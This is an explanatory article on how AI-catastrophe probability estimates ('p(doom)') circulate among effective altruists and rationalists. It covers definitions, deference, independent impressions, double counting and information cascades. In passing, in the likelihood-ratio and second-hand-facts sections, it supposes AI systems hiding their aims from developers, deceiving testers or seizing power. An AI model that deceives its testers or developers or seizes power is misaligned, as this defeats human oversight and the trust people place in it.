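# Deference and double counting in p(doom) estimates among effective altruists and rationalists

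## What p(doom) is and how estimates of it circulate

P(doom) is the probability that a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. P(X) is the standard notation for the probability of an event X, and "doom" began as a dark joke. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the expression first, in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for general readers, introduces it as insiders' shorthand and notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Because there are no past cases to count, people have to estimate the probability by judgement, and they often rely on other people's judgement.

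Suppose a newcomer to the circles where people share p(doom) estimates asks ten acquaintances for theirs over a few weeks. All ten answer "about 20%", but eight of them took the figure from the same essay. The newcomer has heard at most three judgements, the essayist's and those of the other two, and fewer if either of the two got the number from someone who had read the essay. Not knowing this, the newcomer concludes that the question is nearly settled, since ten people who had worked it out separately would hardly agree so closely by chance. Nobody lied to the newcomer, who asked each person only for a number.

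### The two communities and their channels

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape around Oxford from about 2009, and many of its members came to see preventing an AI catastrophe as one of the best ways to do that. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started as a place to practise better reasoning. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that AI much smarter than people would probably kill them. Rationalists habitually put probabilities on their beliefs, which is largely why the question "what's your p(doom)?" sounds natural to them and odd to almost everyone else. The two communities overlap heavily.

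Effective altruists and rationalists exchange estimates in writing on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where readers vote on posts and argue in the comments. Much of this writing also circulates beyond the forums. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast, uses text-to-speech software to turn posts from both communities into audio. It carried Isaac King's LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) to listeners who may never have read the post or its replies. Estimates also circulate through workplaces. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024, shared an office for part of that time with the Centre for Effective Altruism. People also exchange estimates at conferences and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it is easier to repeat a number than to explain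 the definitions behind it.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected from conversations that only a small fraction of the people who pass on AI timelines had worked out their own. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, and he worried that the whole community's knowledge of them might stem from about ten people. He mentioned p(doom) in one sentence, as another case where people could be clearer about whose view they were repeating.

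### What the numbers refer to

An estimate can also lose its meaning when people copy it, because p(doom) has no fixed definition. King lists several meanings and counts about ten more. p(doom) can be the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across the board). According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman uses it for the probability that AI ever kills us. Some people include nuclear war and climate change.

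Published figures vary in the same way. On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He attached no condition to the estimate. It is a lower bound, so repeating it as "10%" changes its meaning.

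Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave an almost identical figure in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where he put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten. But he was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century. By that he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which large numbers of people could survive.

Then there is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Futurism quoted him from a 2023 podcast as seeing a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead". Later, after people had misread figures that he gave on a podcast, he set out a fuller breakdown of his guesses:

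| Event | Christiano's 2023 guess |
|---|---|
| AI takes over, at once or further down the line | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano defined "powerful AI" as AI able to make human labour obsolete, so his ten-year window starts at an unknown date. Someone could honestly report his p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and public lists have him at 50%. Two people who quoted him at 11% and 46% would seem to disagree by a factor of four, though both would be reporting his views. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and advised readers not to defer to any of these numbers.

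Liam Robins, who writes on the EA Forum, is more exact. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, updates a figure of 3.38% from a year earlier, which he had published after a live debate with Liron Shapira, the host of a show called Doom Debates. The reasons are in the article. A reader who remembers only the title has a number with two decimal places and no event, period or condition to go with it. (When the speaker is a public figure the event can be vague at the source: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".)

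The most consequential ambiguity is whether "doom" includes disempowerment, an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so it normally includes disempowerment. Many people treat "doom" and "existential risk" as the same thing, but others do not. In an EA Forum poll question about what doom means, roughly 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, though this was a small, self-selected sample. A comment under King's post gives an example of the resulting confusion. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, thinking of disempowerment. Bob says 5%, thinking of extinction, though he believes disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it as a tradeoff for building AI. Alice wrongly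 concludes that Bob expects people to stay in charge. They agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it is acceptable, and they learn neither fact from exchanging estimates.

Unstated conditions cause similar confusion. Someone might think that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. Leaving other routes to catastrophe aside, her p(doom) is 40% if the question assumes that superintelligence arrives by 2050, and 20% (0.5 × 0.4) if it doesn't. If she says "20%" to someone who assumes the figure is conditional on superintelligence, the listener will take her estimate to be half what it is.

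King concluded that people should drop the term and describe the event, but few have done so. A newcomer who hears "about 20%" from ten people may therefore be hearing answers to different questions. People who copied their estimate from the essay share a definition, provided they remember it.

### Deferring

Both communities would say that the eight readers of the essay deferred, meaning that they gave weight to a view because someone holds it, apart from the reasons that person offers. *Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), which tries to lay out the topic for effective altruists, separates two grounds for doing this. In epistemic deferring, a person gives someone else's view more weight than their own because the other is better placed to know. For example, they might ask a friend who has visited a town where to find good coffee there, or take a lawyer's word that a situation is common. In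 deferring to authority, a person goes along with a view because a social contract requires it. For example, an employee might put up a fire alarm because the boss or the law demands one, regardless of the employee's own opinion of fire alarms.

Deferring to other people's judgement is useful because someone else has better judgement on most questions. Going along with their plans is useful too, because large projects need people who will carry out plans they would not have chosen. Problems start when people confuse the two. A research group might plan its year around a p(doom) of 20% because its staff need a common assumption. If a new recruit later tells a friend "I'd say 20%", the recruit has turned a planning assumption into a belief, and the friend takes it for the recruit's considered judgement. Cotton-Barratt thinks this confusion is easy with a boss, who often does know more, and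 with anyone of high status, since agreeing with such people can win acceptance. He adds that senior people are pleased when others reach their view independently, because that is evidence that the view is good. Junior people therefore have a reason to present borrowed views, including copied estimates, as their own.

Someone who reads an essay arguing for a p(doom) of 20% and accepts that figure because the author is clever is deferring. If they instead test the reasoning and accept the figure because the reasoning holds, they have formed what effective altruists and rationalists call an independent impression, even though every premise came from the author.

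Deferring also comes in degrees, and a commenter under Clarke's post pointed out that people use the word for different operations. They may adopt the other person's probability, move part of the way towards it, or treat the other person's confidence as evidence for the claim. These can move an estimate in opposite directions. Adopting a worried expert's 20% halves the estimate of someone who started at 40% and quadruples the estimate of someone who started at 5%. A listener who hears "I defer to her on this" therefore learns very little without knowing the speaker's starting estimate.

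### Odds and likelihood ratios

Starting estimates matter because people update them on evidence, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a p(doom) of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by this ratio.

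Suppose researchers catch an AI system hiding its aims from its developers, and someone whose p(doom) is 5% thinks this discovery is three times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. Their odds triple from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, but their probability rises to 13.6%, slightly less than triple. The difference is larger at higher starting probabilities. The same evidence would move someone from 50% to 75%, which is only 1.5 times as high.

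The same calculation can be done in reverse to find the likelihood ratio implied by a change in someone's estimate. Robins's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, which raised his odds from about 0.035 to about 0.211. If he meant the same event both times, everything that changed his mind in that year had a combined likelihood ratio of about six.

Other people's opinions are evidence too, but their likelihood ratio is harder to find. The same commenter under Clarke's post proposed that someone with no earlier evidence on a claim should multiply their own odds by the other person's stated odds. Applied to p(doom), this rule can make a listener less worried after hearing from someone more worried. A person at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, who hears "20%", or odds of 1 to 4, drops to odds of 1 to 76, or 1.3%. The rule uses the speaker's stated odds as the likelihood ratio, which is right here only if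 the speaker began at even odds and learned something reassuring. If the speaker also began at 5% and then learned something alarming, their odds rose from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 4.75. A listener who trusts that speaker and has no evidence of their own should also go to 20%.

So the weight of a stated p(doom) depends on the speaker's starting estimate and on what changed it, and a bare "about 20%" includes neither. In the newcomer's case, the essay moved eight of the speakers. Once the newcomer knows what the essay claims, hearing a reader faithfully repeat its figure adds no evidence, because that reader would say "20%" whether or not catastrophe is coming. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the newcomer's odds should not change.

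## Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

The newcomer would have learned more by asking the ten acquaintances for their independent impressions. The usual definition of the term comes from *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021), an EA Forum post by Michael Aird.

Aird defines your independent impression of something as "essentially what you'd believe about that thing if you weren't updating" in light of peer disagreement, meaning your knowledge of what other people believe and how trustworthy their judgement on the topic seems. The impression can draw on other people's reasons, as far as you know them, "but not the mere fact that they believe what they believe". Your all-things-considered belief can, and in Aird's view probably should, also take peer disagreement into account.

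A person could spend a year reading only Yudkowsky and still have an independent impression, provided that his arguments themselves persuaded her. Her impression has to leave out the thought that he is probably right because he has worked on this for two decades, and also the thought that he is probably wrong because most computer scientists disagree with him. Both may be good reasons to change her mind, but they belong in her all-things-considered belief.

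An independent impression has to exclude other people's agreement as well as the disagreement Aird writes about. Suppose someone reaches a p(doom) of 20% from her own reading, then learns that several people she respects also say 20%. Her estimate may not change, but their agreement will probably make her more confident in it, so an encouraging research result will lower it less.

In Aird's own example, his independent impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia could plausibly be more likely than extinction, and that people should give such risks more priority. Few others who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so his all-things-considered belief was closer to the prevailing view among them, and he used that belief to choose his research and career. He still wanted to state his independent impression sometimes, because a community whose members only report their all-things-considered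 beliefs could end up too certain and too uniform.

Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs need separate names because an all-things-considered belief may already include the listener's own view. *Share Impressions Before Credences* (Gertler 2018) gives the example of Aaron and Max, two equally good weather forecasters who each average their own figure with the other's. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and tells Max, who had thought 80% and now moves to 70%. Max reports the 70%, which already includes Aaron's 60%, so Aaron partly averages his view with itself and moves to 65%. If Max had reported his original 80%, both would have ended at 70%.

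### How the idea got its name

According to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Independent impression*, the idea goes back to a comment Rolf Nelson left in April 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog Yudkowsky wrote for before he started LessWrong. Nelson regretted the "lack of generally-accepted terminology" for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others".

Another contributor, Hal Finney, took this up the same day in *Naming Beliefs* (2008), asking readers for a name and explaining why one would help. When people guess how many beans are in a jar by calling out guesses in turn, the answers are less accurate than when everyone writes a guess down, because later speakers adjust to earlier ones, perhaps without noticing. The nearest existing term Finney could think of was "Devil's Advocacy", which he admitted did not fit. A devil's advocate argues for a position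 on purpose, whereas Nelson meant what a person actually finds when looking at the question.

Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", and Anna Salamon, another regular in those discussions, seconded it. He also proposed "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", and the economist Robin Hanson offered "independent belief" and "first impression". No term was the clear favorite. "First" and "initial" would have been misleading, since someone can hear a friend's p(doom) before thinking about AI and form an independent impression afterwards, though that is harder than forming the impression first.

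Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, looked for habits that would help accurate beliefs spread through a community and contain inaccurate ones, even when people don't know which is which, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether they carry germs. They considered a rule that people should pass on only what they have checked for themselves, but thought it extremely restrictive because anyone can check only a tiny share of what they believe. They preferred Nelson's idea of using separate words, with "individual impressions" for those "based only on evidence we've ourselves verified" and "beliefs" for views that also take in evidence from other people's impressions.

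Salamon and Rayhawk's wording is much stricter than Aird's later definition. A reader who follows an argument about deceptive AI and finds it sound has an independent impression in Aird's sense, even if she hasn't run the experiments it cites or been inside an AI laboratory. On Salamon and Rayhawk's wording, almost nobody would have an individual impression of p(doom), since nearly all the relevant evidence reaches people second-hand.

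People made little use of the idea for the next eight years. In 2017 Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, applied it in several blog posts, including *Want like want want* and *Impression track records*. Around the same time, Lewis (2017) independently drew an equivalent distinction in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In his example, someone gives a claim a credence of 0.8 by their own lights and 0.6 after accounting for their peers' views. Claire Zabel pointed out in a comment that his two terms matched "independent impressions" and "all-things-considered beliefs".

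People who accept the distinction can disagree about how far apart the two numbers should be. Lewis thought that, other things being equal, how a question seems to you should weigh no more than how it seems to someone else. Someone who gives other people's opinions no weight could also accept the distinction, but their two numbers would always be the same.

### Inside views and inclinations

Lewis also called his first figure a personal "inside view", and many people in both communities use the term this way, though psychologists had already been using it for something else. One commenter under Gertler's post described an inside view as the model and credence a person has before any "social updating".

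In psychology, an inside view is a forecast built from the details of the case, and an outside view is a forecast built from how similar cases turned out. Daniel Kahneman, who introduced the terms with Amos Tversky, liked to illustrate them with a textbook he helped write in Israel. Based on its own progress, the team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years to finish the book.

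The psychologists' distinction is about the method a person uses, while Aird's is about whether a belief takes account of other people's opinions on the question. Someone who sets p(doom) at 1% because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world is taking an outside view, but the 1% is also her independent impression if she chose that comparison and weighed it herself. Her neighbour, who adopts 40% from a researcher with a detailed story about how AI systems will seize power, is relying on an inside view, but it is the researcher's view, so the 40% is not the neighbour's independent impression. A forum user called Emrik suggested renaming Aird's pair "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", and Aird declined for much the same reason.

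"On the inside view I'm at 30%" could mean that the speaker has ignored other people's opinions, or that she has ignored past cases. A listener who wants to combine her figure with other people's needs to know which.

The philosopher Zach Barnett describes something much closer to Aird's idea in *Six Roles for Inclination*. In his example, Ash is one of five players on a logic team that scores whenever a majority votes for the right answer. She works out that the answer is yes, then sees that Violet, the team's best player, has answered no, and concludes that Violet is probably right. Ash may still do better to vote yes, because her vote matters only when the other four are split two against two. If Violet is right 90% of the time, the others are each right 75% of the time and all five players' errors are independent, the team gets about 93% of problems right when everyone votes for their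 own answer, compared with 90% when they all copy Violet.

Barnett calls Ash's "yes" an inclination, meaning a judgement based on her own assessment of the core evidence (here the logic problem), setting aside other people's opinions. An inclination is different from a belief about what the core evidence supports. Ash believes that the problem, properly solved, probably supports "no", because Violet got "no". Similarly, someone who weighs the arguments about AI and gets a p(doom) of 5% has an independent impression of 5%, even if she believes that a better thinker would get 20% from the same arguments.

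Barnett also rejects the wording that Finney and Aird both used, which describes what a person *would* believe without the opinions of others. Suppose Ash always peeks unless she is the only team member present, and that solving problems alone makes her so anxious that her mind goes blank. Without Violet's answer she would believe nothing, yet she clearly has an answer of her own. Similarly, many people who now have a considered view on p(doom) would never have thought about AI catastrophe if nobody around them had been worried. Taken literally, the wording implies that they have no independent impression. Barnett instead treats the inclination as a judgement that the person makes now while leaving some evidence out, as jurors do when a judge tells them to disregard a video that the police obtained without a warrant. Aird's definition works better when read this way.

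It can be hard to tell what leaving evidence out involves, so Barnett gives two cases. In one, Ash shows that a statement is true in every possible case. She recalls that such a statement is called a "tautology" and gives that as her answer. Violet disagrees, and Ash starts to suspect that "tautology" means "contradiction". She could now reach Violet's answer by her own reasoning, but her inclination has not changed, because her only ground for the new meaning is Violet's disagreement. When she sets aside Violet's opinion, she must also set aside whatever rested on it alone. In the other case, Violet's answer prompts Ash to recheck her working, and she finds a mistake. Her new answer is her own, even though she would not have rechecked without Violet.

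Someone whose p(doom) is 5% might hear a worried expert say 40%. If she goes back to the arguments, notices that she had ignored the possibility that AI systems hide their aims, and raises her estimate to 15%, her independent impression is now 15%. If she raises it because she assumes the expert has seen some danger she missed, only her all-things-considered belief has changed.

Even carefully formed independent impressions can share errors, because "independent" means only that each person has left out others' opinions. Barnett notes that if Violet goes wrong only on problems that Ash can't solve either, Ash's own answer is no check on Violet's and Ash should just copy her. If all eight of the newcomer's essay readers had tested the essay's reasoning and accepted it, they would have had eight independent impressions, but a flaw that is hard to spot would still have misled them all.

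### Borrowed models

People often put their own numbers into someone else's model. Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives a sample statement from a speaker who has done this with "bio anchors", a framework from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. The report estimates when people could afford to train a transformative AI by comparing the computation it would need with the computation in brains and in evolution. The speaker thought for thirty minutes and reached a median of 2030, but she adds that she doesn't know whether she accepts all of the report's assumptions.

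A reader's p(doom) can depend on how many steps an author lists, even when the reader chooses every probability herself. Suppose an author divides the path to catastrophe into five steps, all of which must happen, and the reader gives each step a 70% chance, given the ones before it. Her estimate is 17%. If the author had described the same path in three steps, 70% for each would have given 34%. In principle, the reader would give larger chances to smaller steps and get the same result either way, but someone choosing the probabilities in half an hour probably won't.

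Under Barnett's rule about setting evidence aside, the 17% is the reader's independent impression if she has examined the five steps and thinks they cover the ways things could go wrong. If she uses the steps only because their author is well regarded, setting aside the author's reputation removes the model too and leaves her with no estimate. She can still honestly report a conditional judgement of 17% if the model is right. Clarke's speaker does the same for timelines when she mentions the assumptions she hasn't checked.

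### Arguments and the people who make them

Emrik argued in the comments on Clarke's post that people often defer without realizing it. When someone tells you AI is some number of years away for technical reasons XYZ, you may think the reasons are changing your mind, when "your brain was actually just using XYZ as excuses to defer to them". Emrik thought that what people take for technical evidence is nearly always testimony, at least to some degree. Another commenter described something similar about the danger of AI. The argument about unfriendly AI had made sense to them when they read Yudkowsky in 2014 and 2015, but they had "mostly" been deferring to him because they had noticed how much smarter he was.

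Clarke, replying to a different commenter, kept to the usual definition, under which being persuaded by an argument is not deferring. Both can be right, since Clarke was explaining what "deferring" means and Emrik was doubting whether people can tell when they are doing it. Emrik had no data, and "nearly always" may be too strong, but the worry is hard to dismiss because people would feel persuaded whether or not they were deferring.

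One way to check whether an impression is independent is to imagine the same argument coming from a stranger and see whether it is still convincing. Another uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which Barnett draws on. On her view, people who understand why something is true can explain it, defend the explanation against objections and refute rival explanations. Someone who says "20%, because we won't be able to control systems smarter than us" but can't answer the first objection probably took the conclusion from someone else rather than reaching it through that reason.

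The author's identity can also be legitimate evidence about whether an argument is sound. Suppose a reader checks a long argument and finds no mistakes, but knows that she often misses them. If the author is a careful logician, the argument is more likely to be free of mistakes. She should use that fact in her all-things-considered belief, but her independent impression has to treat the argument as if a stranger had written it, and so include all her doubts about her own checking. The definition is clear in this case, but few people could say how much of their confidence in an argument came from knowing who wrote it.

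A commenter under Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. For example, if the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, people in AI safety who don't take him seriously may become more confident that AGI is close. An independent impression has to leave out this change too, because it is based only on the fact that he holds the view.

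Emrik also pointed out that arguments have usually been heavily filtered before they reach anyone. The person who gave you an argument might not have told you the counterarguments, and whatever led you to talk to that person is a filter too. Suppose there are six good arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe and six equally good ones that it won't, and that each argument for catastrophe doubles a reader's odds while each argument against halves them. A reader who starts at 50% and hears all twelve will still be at 50%. If a worried friend passes on only the six arguments for catastrophe, her odds rise to 64 to 1, or over 98%.

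The 98% is an independent impression by Aird's definition, because the person who reached it gave no weight to her friend's opinion and judged each argument on its merits. She is still badly wrong about the balance of the arguments. Independent impressions leave out other people's conclusions, but other people also select the material she reasons from.

Emrik's advice was to take the arguments and try to adjust for how they were filtered. But to do that she has to consider what her friend believes and whether he would mention the other side, which is the kind of knowledge Aird tells her to leave out of her independent impression. The sensible reading is that she may use it to work out which arguments she hasn't heard, as long as she doesn't treat her friend's worry as evidence about AI. In practice these two uses are hard to separate.

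### Second-hand facts

The most general objection, and one of the oldest, comes from Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*. He thought that using separate words for impressions and beliefs was the most promising concrete suggestion in Salamon and Rayhawk's post, but he saw "a whole range of indirection" and asked where the cutoff would be. He gave the example of something he recently looked up in an encyclopedia and someone else vaguely remembers looking up long ago, and asked, "is that my impression or my belief?"

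On Salamon and Rayhawk's wording, it's a belief for both people, since neither has verified the entry. Aird's wording is less clear. Someone who trusts an encyclopedia on the population of France accepts a claim because of who made it, which looks like deferring. But if that kept a view from counting as an independent impression, nobody would have any. A commenter on Gertler's post raised the same problem, noting that almost all information comes from outside, even the GDP of the United States, and suggested excluding only other people's beliefs. That helps only a little, because a GDP figure is also something other people believe.

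A better answer is to make the impression relative to the question. An independent impression of p(doom) can rest on trusted reports about other things but has to leave out other people's opinions about p(doom). This handles the easy cases, but Hanson's range comes back in between:

| What someone accepts on trust | How near it comes to a p(doom) |
|---|---|
| The price of computer chips | Far away; many steps of her own reasoning remain |
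| A report that an AI system deceived its testers | Still a fact about one event, though somebody chose to report it |
| A researcher's judgement that nobody will be able to train such deception away | Close; it settles much of the question |
| The researcher's own p(doom) | It is the answer |

People will disagree about the third row. Someone who takes the researcher's word on deception and reasons from there to 30% hasn't copied anyone's p(doom), but much of her 30% still depends on the researcher's opinion. If five people do the same, their figures may differ but will all depend on that one judgement, and two labels can't show this. Another commenter under Salamon and Rayhawk's post noted that some languages make finer distinctions. In Eastern Pomo, a Native American language of California, a verb takes one of four endings according to whether the speaker knows a thing directly, perceived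 it by a sense other than sight, inferred it or heard it from someone.

Hanson's vague memory adds a further problem, because people tend to forget where a belief came from before they forget the belief. Someone who took a 20% estimate from an essay in 2019 may now remember the number and a few of the arguments, but not that she copied it. If asked for her independent impression, she'll sincerely say 20%. Emrik thought people find it hard to keep the two kinds of belief separate for long, and a later commenter under Aird's post worried that they would "bleed into each other".

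An independent impression should sometimes take into account the fact that others hold a belief. Barnett describes a historian who is trying to work out what a dead thinker believed and learns what the thinker's contemporaries took him to believe. The historian would be foolish to ignore their opinions, since they may have talked to the thinker, and Barnett concedes that simply setting testimony aside gives the wrong answer here. In forecasts of AI catastrophe, other people's beliefs also matter because the outcome depends partly on what people do. If the heads of AI companies believe that the risk is high, they may take more precautions, so a forecaster has to consider their beliefs. She can use them to predict how the companies will behave without treating them as expert testimony about the danger, though it takes some care to keep the two uses separate.

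Finally, some people have no impression to report. In *A Fundamental Question of Group Rationality*, a LessWrong discussion of beliefs that people hold against their own impressions, one participant tentatively offered "AI hard takeoff before 2100", meaning that AI would go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The participant also saw no reason to exclude quantum chromodynamics, the physics of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The reply was that on such subjects it's more often a case of "impressions don't point anywhere" than of impressions pointing the other way. A newcomer who has thought about AI for an afternoon may be in that position with p(doom). If someone presses her for an independent impression, she may say 50% or repeat the last figure she heard, and the listener will record a judgement she never made. Clarke's sample sentences for timelines include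 one for people like her: "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to".

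## How one estimate comes to be counted many times

When asked for a number, few people answer that they have no view of their own. This is why Clarke worries, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that the community's knowledge of timelines might stem from about ten people. His premises are that many people report timelines because it has become fashionable to ask, that few of them have formed an independent impression, and that they seldom say how they arrived at their numbers. If so, he suspects, everyone is updating on everyone else's views as though they were independent.

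The premise that people repeat estimates without naming their source matters most. If people always named it, a listener could group the reports by source and count each source once, and it would matter much less that few people had worked out an estimate themselves.

Clarke's figure of ten was an illustration. (He also asked forum users whom they deferred to on timelines, and 91 of them answered, according to *Deference on AI timelines survey results*.) Evan Gaensbauer, who commented under the post, had spent a year asking people whom they were deferring to. They generally didn't say, and some answered "I've just heard a lot of people saying this". Someone who gives that answer is making the mistake Clarke describes, because they treat the number of people as evidence without knowing how many of them judged for themselves. But most of Gaensbauer's conversations took place online, where he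 allowed that people may find it tedious to explain themselves, so those who didn't say may still have had an answer.

Ten careful forecasters who agreed would still be worth listening to. But if two hundred people repeat those forecasters' estimates, it is a mistake to count two hundred independent judgements when there are only ten, or fewer if the ten had read one another.

Clarke expected several harms. New evidence would move people's timelines too little, and the community could come to think it had more or less settled the question. People who talk mostly to each other would converge on similar timelines for no good reason, though he didn't think this was always bad, since different groups should do serious work on different assumptions. People who never discuss how they defer also never have to check whether their way of doing it makes sense.

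Clarke mentioned p(doom) only in passing, but his argument easily applies to it, and the problem is in one respect worse because nobody can score a p(doom) of 20% until the catastrophe has happened or become impossible. People who forecast that a certain kind of AI would exist by 2025 can already check whether they were right, but people who copied a p(doom) figure can keep repeating it for decades without an outcome that would make them reconsider it.

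### From one figure to many reports

Suppose a researcher publishes an essay that gives a p(doom) of 20%, with a definition, a time span and a list of doubts. A reader adopts the figure because she thinks the researcher knows more than she does. When someone at a party asks for her p(doom), she says "about 20%". Nobody asks where she got the number, so she doesn't mention the essay. Her listener, whose own estimate was 5%, assumes she has studied the question and moves to 15%. A month later all three answer a forum poll, and a journalist writes that AI watchers put the risk at 15% to 20%. The researcher reads the article, sees that other people give roughly his figure, and stops mentioning his doubts.

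The reader didn't say where her number came from, and everyone after her reasoned sensibly from what they heard. The listener's 15% is especially hard to recognise as a copy because he moved only part of the way towards the number he heard. To anyone reading the poll, the small difference looks like a sign that he thought for himself.

People also alter estimates as they pass them on. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, complained that news articles about its revised timelines contained substantial errors, and asked readers not to assume that the articles matched what it had written or believed. Its post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists a Guardian article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The group was correcting reports of its timelines, but a reader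 who saw only that headline could easily take it for a forecast of doom. Anyone who adopted the view in such an article would be deferring to an opinion that the forecasters may never have held.

Gaensbauer remembered a real case from 2018, again about AI's abilities rather than catastrophe. More than a dozen people told him that AI would very soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why they thought so, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted were saying it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who also cited smart people they knew, and he traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind. When Gaensbauer told the story in 2022, he had forgotten which threshold it was, but he recalled that AI reached it about a year after those conversations.

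So Hassabis was right, and he was a good person to ask because he ran a leading laboratory and could see work that outsiders couldn't. The dozen people held a true belief for a respectable reason, but they all had the same reason. Someone who counted them separately would have been far more confident than one executive's word could justify, and just as confident if he had been wrong. Gaensbauer remembered that "almost nobody could or would explain their reasoning".

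### Chains, common sources and loops

The people in Gaensbauer's story formed a deference chain, in which one person adopts a view from another who had adopted it from someone else. A listener who meets only the last person in the chain hears the view once, though she may mistake that person for its origin. If she meets several people from the chain, she may count the same view several times. A commenter under Cotton-Barratt's post illustrated this with an invented conversation. Jemima claims that people whose names start with J are generally very smart. Mark is a bit confused but accepts it, since Jemima has more experience of having such a name. Mary finds the claim odd but goes along because two people believe it and she is only one. Bill then sees three people who agree. The only evidence is Jemima's experience, and the rest is "a bunch of parroting".

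Several people may share a common source, taking their estimates directly from the same person or report, as the newcomer's eight acquaintances took theirs from one essay. Cotton-Barratt is fairly relaxed about a community that defers to a single expert report or prediction market, because everyone can see what is happening. But they can see it only if people mention the source. If all eight acquaintances say they use the essay's figure, the newcomer can count it as one estimate.

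In a loop, a person hears their own view back as someone else's. For example, a researcher might tell a colleague that his p(doom) is 30%. The colleague repeats it to a friend at another organisation, and a year later the friend tells the researcher that people where she works are at about 30%. He becomes more confident, though he has learned nothing new about AI. Loops are especially harmful because they can mislead the person whose judgement others rely on.

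*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of economic research on how people learn from each other, describes the loops as arising when people act repeatedly within a network. One person's action influences a series of observers, and that person later observes them.

Nobody knows how common deference loops are among people who discuss AI risk. Emrik, the forum user who doubted that people can tell when they are deferring, told Clarke he hoped the survey would catch some "deference cycles", mostly for fun. In an earlier comment on Cotton-Barratt's post, he had argued that effective altruists probably have few of them, because junior people defer to senior people and senior people try not to conform. As long as opinions pass mainly from senior to junior people, less evidence gets counted twice, and a respected person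 can correct a mistaken group. But this requires senior people to ignore the views of their juniors and of each other, and Cotton-Barratt observed that the people others defer to often got much of their own view by deferring.

### Information cascades

People on the forums often call all of this an "information cascade". LessWrong's wiki entry *Information Cascades* says one occurs "when people update on other people's beliefs", perhaps rationally, and end up with a self-reinforcing community opinion that may not match reality. That definition covers chains, common sources and loops, but economists use the term more narrowly.

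The narrower idea of an informational cascade comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade has begun when people rationally make the same choice regardless of their private information. One example in the paper is a manuscript that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns of the rejections, and knows that her own reading is fallible, has good reason to lean towards rejecting it too. At some point the earlier decisions outweigh anything a referee could find in the manuscript, and every later referee rejects it regardless of her own opinion.

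In their simplest model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the reasons for them, and each person also has a private hunch that is right more often than not. Suppose the choice is whether to leave a job to work on AI safety. Ann goes first, and her hunch is favourable, so she moves. Bob can infer her hunch from her choice. If his is also favourable, he moves too, and if it isn't, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say he moves. Carol knows that Ann's hunch was favourable and that Bob's probably was, so she should move even if her own hunch is against it. Dan, who is next, realises that Carol would have moved in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

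If each hunch is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula implies that a long line of people will end up making the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. That is only slightly better than one person acting alone on a hunch, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If people could see each other's hunches, a long enough line would almost certainly make the right choice.

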